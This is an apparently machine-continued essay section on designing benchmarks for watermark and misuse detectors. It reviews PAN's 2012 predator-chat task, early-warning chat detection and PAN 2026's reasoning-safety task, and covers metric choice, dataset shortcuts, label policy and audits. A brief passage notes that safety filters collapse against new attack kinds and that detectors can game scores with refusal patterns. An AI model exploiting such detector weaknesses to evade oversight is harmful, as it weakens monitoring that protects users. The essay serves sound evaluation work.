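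Watermark detectors can also become less reliable over time. When a new model is more certain of its next word, the key has less influence over which word is chosen, so the watermark may be weaker. Human writing changes too. When Dao and colleagues set thresholds on web text from one year and tested them on text from later years, the share of bad keys grew for several watermarks, fastest for SynthID-Text's calibrated detector. An organiser can measure both effects by freezing a detector and its threshold, then running it every six months on marked texts from the provider's newest model and on clean texts from the same months.

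## Applying the design to misuse detection

Organisers can't look up the right labels for misuse as they can in a watermark test. The label depends on who is talking, what they intend, the earlier conversation and a policy that may change. For example, a message that is flirtation between adults may be a crime if one person is 13. Real cases are rare, usually private and sometimes illegal to possess. PAN has run two competitions under these conditions, one on chat logs in 2012 and one on the reasoning of language models in 2026.

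### The chat logs of 2012

PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012) required its sixteen teams to find the users who were trying to obtain sexual favours from others, and then to find the lines that showed this most clearly.

Conversations with real victims would have been the best material. But as one of the organisers explains (Inches (2015), in *Statistical Models for the Analysis of Short User-Generated Documents*), the police were reluctant to share any. The organisers turned to Perverted Justice, a website that published chats between convicted offenders and adult volunteers who had posed as teenagers. They took the harmless conversations from other sites:

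| Source | Kind of conversation | Conversations in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Perverted Justice | Offenders and adult decoys | 5,321 |
| Omegle | Anonymous strangers, some talking about sex | 100,482 |
| Two archives of public chat channels | Mostly software and web standards | 49,325 |

The organisers included the Omegle chats to make the test harder, since a detector that only looked for sexual words would flag many of them. They split every conversation wherever nobody had written for 25 minutes, dropped pieces of more than 150 messages, and replaced user names with codes.

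The organisers also had to decide how rare predators should be. Researchers studying a file-sharing network had found that 0.25% of searches were for child abuse material. The organisers chose a higher share for predator conversations, just under 4%, because they thought the task would be infeasible otherwise. Predators made up a much smaller share of users. Peersman, Vaassen and colleagues (2012), in *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms*, counted 142 among the 97,671 users in the training data, or 0.15%. The test data had 254 among about 219,000 users.

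### Two measures and a dispute about them

The organisers ranked teams with a weighted version of F1:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The F-score gives recall more weight than precision when β is above 1, and less when it is below 1. The organisers chose a β of 0.5 for finding predators, to save police officers from checking innocent people. For finding lines they chose 3, to collect as much evidence as possible. The team that did best at finding predators scored 0.935 on that task but only 0.0002 on finding lines, where the best score was 0.476.

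Peersman and colleagues say scores on lines were low because the training data had no labelled lines and no guidelines said what counted as grooming. They wrote their own dictionary of suspicious expressions and submitted 4,717 lines, of which the organisers accepted 1,688. Part of a team's score therefore depended on guessing the organisers' definition.

They also thought that the organisers had the weights the wrong way round. An investigator who starts with 32,000 users needs a short list that leaves out almost no predators, and then a few striking lines for each person on it. Their own validation results show how much depends on this choice:

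| Detector | Predators found, of 60 | Innocent users flagged | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges single messages | 56 | 93 | 0.43 |
| Combined system | 51 | 3 | 0.92 |

The first detector misses four predators and the second misses nine, yet the second scores more than twice as high. The right weighting depends on the use. An automatic ban needs high precision, while a list for human review is still useful with dozens of false alarms. Organisers should state the intended use and publish the raw counts, so readers with another use can calculate their own score.

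### Shortcuts in the 2012 data

Each class came from its own websites, the arrangement most likely to produce shortcuts. The most frequent words in the public channels included "bugzilla" and "html5", which a detector can use to rule out grooming without understanding them.

A less obvious shortcut was the number of conversations per user. According to Peersman and colleagues, 95% of all users appeared in only one conversation, but only 20% of the predators did. A rule that flags anyone with two or more conversations would have an AUC of about (0.80 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.875, far above the 0.60 at which an organiser should stop a release. The difference probably arose because Perverted Justice published long exchanges, which the 25-minute rule cut into many pieces, while Omegle connected strangers who chatted once. Inches acknowledges another participant's related criticism that a predator's conversations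 always involved the same two people.

The test was also only partly secret. The predators' chats were already on the web, so PAN asked teams not to use search engines and had to trust them to comply. PAN (2012) has since released the data as an open download, in a file labeled as containing both test and training data.

### Decoys instead of victims

The most serious criticism is that chats with decoys may not represent chats with real victims. Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz (2021), in *Implications of Using Internet Sting Corpora to Approximate Underage Victims*, obtained transcripts from American police agencies and compared 20 chats with real victims, 20 with volunteer decoys and 20 with police decoys. Two people marked the stages and tactics of grooming in each chat, and the three groups differed significantly. Earlier psychological research had suggested that decoy chats tend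 to be shorter and more direct because decoys want evidence for an arrest, and that offenders who fall for decoys may differ from those who succeed in grooming children.

Virginia Tech's *PJ vs IGDD Datasets* compares the Perverted Justice chats with Instagram conversations that real teenagers donated. The adults posing as teenagers wrote very differently from real teenagers, and much like the predators they were talking to. Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021), in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, add that threats and extortion occur in real cases but hardly at all in the decoy chats, whose language is dated and has no emojis.

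A score of 0.935 therefore shows that software can separate sting-operation chats from other chats. It doesn't show how many real victims the software would protect. The organisers had little choice in 2012, but even 50 real cases, tested on police computers, would have shown whether the systems still ranked in the same order.

### Warnings that come in time

Finding a predator in a finished chat helps a prosecutor, but a child needs a warning while the chat is still going on. PAN's short pieces, in no particular order, cannot test this. Vogt and colleagues therefore combined 497 complete predator chats with harmless pieces from PAN's data. Their detector reads the latest 50 messages each time a new one arrives. They multiply its F1 by a speed factor, which is 1 minus the median of this penalty over the detected chats:

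penalty = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−*p*(*l* − 1)))

where *l* is the number of messages before the warning. They set *p* so that the penalty is 0 after the first message and 0.5 after 90. Their best model typically gave a warning after 18 messages. It had an F1 of 0.89 and a speed of 0.91, for a combined score of 0.81.

The weak point is the harmless data, as Vogt and colleagues acknowledge. The predator chats average 2,075 messages, while the harmless pieces average only 36. A detector that runs after every message has many more chances to raise a false alarm in a long harmless chat than in a short piece. If it wrongly flags 1% of 36-message pieces and the errors are independent, it will flag about 43% of harmless chats with 2,000 messages. The true figure would be lower if the errors cluster in a few chats. A benchmark for monitoring chatbot accounts has the same problem and should report false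 alarms per account per month as well as per conversation.

### The safety of AI reasoning

In the second half of PAN's 2026 Reasoning Trajectory Detection task, detectors judge whether a model's reasoning is safe, and harmless questions with alarming words serve as controls. PAN built the data on ReasoningShield, a collection from 2025, and had people label the test by hand, both for whole trajectories and for 10,312 single steps. The share of each label changed a great deal between the sets:

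| Label | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,150 (85%) | 1,238 (56%) | 1,281 (45%) |
| Potentially unsafe | 41 (1%) | 334 (15%) | 491 (17%) |
| Unsafe | 888 (15%) | 628 (29%) | 1,060 (37%) |

The reasoning in the test was also much shorter than in the training data, and only 40% of the test questions were entirely or mostly in English. Seven teams entered. The winner, Bit-by-Bit, combined existing safety models and scored 0.75 on macro-F1. The organisers' baseline scored 0.57, and three teams scored below it. Macro-F1 was a good choice of measure because a program that called everything unsafe would have scored only 0.35.

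Including harmless questions with alarming words was also a good choice, but the published results do not show how often each detector flagged them. A detector could react to single words and still have a respectable average score. The leaderboard also has no separate score for the final answers, although teams had to judge them as part of the task. Organisers could fix both omissions with a table of error rates for each type of question.

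One entry suggests that detectors can do fairly well without following the reasoning. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* describes a method that uses a language model to judge whether the question is harmful, then searches the reasoning for refusals with more than 100 patterns in 22 languages. It classifies a trajectory as safe if the question is harmless or the reasoning contains a refusal, and it scored 0.64, well above the baseline. This method may be sensible for a product, but the task was meant to reveal unsafe reasoning behind an acceptable answer. A baseline given only the question would show how much of the score doesn't depend on the reasoning.

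Detectors did worst at finding the unsafe steps. The best score was 0.31, and Condrey came second with 0.27 by copying the whole trajectory's label onto each step. Condrey concludes that most steps in the test share their trajectory's label, but the counts only partly support this. If every step shared its trajectory's label and trajectories were equally long, 55% of the steps would be unsafe, or 37% if the steps of "potentially unsafe" trajectories counted as safe. The actual share is 31%. Condrey may have come second mainly because the other systems did badly.

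The scoring formula could also have lowered every result. It divides zero by zero when a trajectory has no unsafe steps and the detector correctly finds none. PAN refers readers to its code for such cases. If the code scores them as 0, even a perfect detector cannot reach 1. Organisers can check for this by scoring the answer key against itself.

### Labels and policy versions

The ranking counts "potentially unsafe" as unsafe, a policy decision that determines the correct answer for 491 of the 2,832 test items. A detector that perfectly applied a narrower definition of harm, flagging all the unsafe items and none of the potentially unsafe ones, would have an F1 of 0.84 for the safe class and 0.81 for the unsafe class, for an overall score of 0.83. The teams had only 41 training examples from which to learn what the organisers counted as unsafe.

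Authorship labels don't have this problem, since a text keeps its author whatever the organisers decide. For misuse, a benchmark needs a procedure for changing labels:

1. Write the policy as dated, numbered rules, and record with each label which rule decided it.
2. Have two people label every item independently. Publish how often they disagree, and report results on the disputed items separately, because a detector's "errors" there may be reasonable.
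3. When a rule changes, relabel the items it affects and keep the old labels. Run the stored detectors against both versions, so that readers can see how much of a change in score comes from the policy.
4. Give detectors the policy as part of the input, and include some conversations that two policies treat differently. A detector that reads the policy should change its answer on these and nowhere else.

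The fourth step tests whether a detector can apply a new rule without being retrained, which companies need because retraining for each new rule is slow. It also checks for memorised labels, since a detector that has only learned last year's labels will keep producing them.

### Finding enough rare cases

Suppose an organiser expects a detector to find 90% of misuse and wants to know the rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of true cases required is

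*n* = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

A requirement of 138 cases is modest, and the 254 predators in the 2012 competition were more than enough. But if one conversation in 10,000 is misuse, a random sample needs about 1.4 million conversations to include 138 cases, and people have to read all of them.

Reading only the conversations the detector flags saves work but doesn't show how many cases it missed. Suppose it flags 2,000 of the 1.4 million conversations, and reviewers confirm 126 cases. They then read 10,000 of the unflagged conversations and find none. That result is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, or roughly 420 missed cases among all the unflagged conversations, so the detector may have found nearly every case or as few as 23% of them.

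Reviewers can do better by reading more of the conversations that the detector nearly flagged, as long as they record each conversation's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. They can also pool the flags of several detectors that work in different ways. Another source is cases found without a detector, through user complaints or police inquiries. These cases are probably easier to detect than other misuse, as Rosso and colleagues suspected of known plagiarism cases. If they did resemble the rest, about 138 would be enough.

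The organisers should count people as well as conversations. One predator in the 2012 training data appears in 182 conversations, and an organiser learns much less from 182 conversations with the same person than from 138 with different people.

### What other evaluations add

Because misuse is rare, a detector is useful only if it hardly ever flags harmless conversations. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on safety detection and on detecting invented facts, under strict limits on false positives. Letting a model reason before it answered improved its overall accuracy but reduced the share of true cases it caught at these limits. An organiser who ranks detectors by accuracy, or by macro-F1 as PAN did in 2026, might therefore choose the worse one for monitoring a large service.

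A 2025 evaluation by Young, which Condrey cites, shows how quickly a good result can disappear. The leading safety filters fell from 91% to 34% when they met new kinds of attack. A benchmark with a fixed, public list of harmful requests would have missed this. The three data sets described above are no better protected against ageing:

| Data set | Hidden test | New items | Protection against shortcuts |
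|---|---|---|---|
| PAN, 2012 | Labels only, and the predators' chats were already public | None | Sexual chats between adults, but separate sources for each class |
| Vogt and colleagues, 2021 | No, built from existing data | None | The same adult chats, and the same separate sources |
| PAN, 2026 | Labels only, since teams received the test inputs | First edition | Harmless questions with alarming words, but no separate score for them |

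### New kinds of misuse matter more than new generators

A test of AI-text detectors most needs text from models they have never seen. In the first half of the 2026 task, on who wrote the reasoning, 14 of the 18 generators were absent from the training and validation data. New generators matter less for safety detection, because a request for help with fraud is harmful whichever model answers it. They still matter somewhat when they reason at a different length or refuse in different words.

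The test should mainly cover kinds of misuse held out from training. Organisers can train detectors on fraud and harassment, for example, and test them on a third category, with harmless questions on the same subject serving as controls. They can hold out a language in the same way. PAN changed language, length and the share of unsafe items all at once, so its results cannot show which change hurt performance.

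### Tests on data that nobody may release

Software submission is more useful here than anywhere else in this field. Ringenberg and colleagues could study real victims' chats only under an ethics protocol, and Vogt and colleagues point out that many countries, including Germany, forbid anyone outside a criminal investigation from obtaining such material. Even PAN's servers shouldn't hold it. But a police agency could run the submitted containers on its own computers and publish only the counts. Teams would train on decoy chats and debug their programs on invented ones. They should see no output from the real test, including error messages.

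This was not possible with the 2026 entries because PAN accepted answer files instead of programs. For AI misuse, organisers can compromise by publishing the harmless controls and keeping the harmful requests and answers private.

### The argument for company traffic

Companies object that only their own traffic is a realistic test. They see what people ask in every language, and they know the true share of misuse and the history of each account. Benchmark builders have to invent cases or use old ones, and the 2012 decoys show how far such cases can be from reality. Vogt and colleagues concede that companies such as Microsoft and YouTube, which screen chats or comments for grooming, have far more data than academic researchers.

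Outsiders cannot check a company's own results. Vogt and colleagues knew of no published performance figures for the systems already in use. The company also writes the policy, chooses the sample and often uses the detector under test to find the "true cases", which makes the detection rate look higher than it is. Two companies' figures are not comparable if the companies define misuse differently.

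Both sides are right, so a credible evaluation needs both kinds of test. A company can measure false alarms well on its own traffic, since a random sample of 10,000 conversations will be almost entirely harmless. An outside auditor should draw the sample after the company has frozen the detector and the policy. Auditors and staff should then label it on the company's premises without seeing the detector's scores. To measure the detection rate, the auditor can bring a sealed set of cases that were found without using the detector. Running the same set at several companies under one written policy would give the public its first comparable figures. Comparing the set with each company's traffic would show whether it still resembles what people do.
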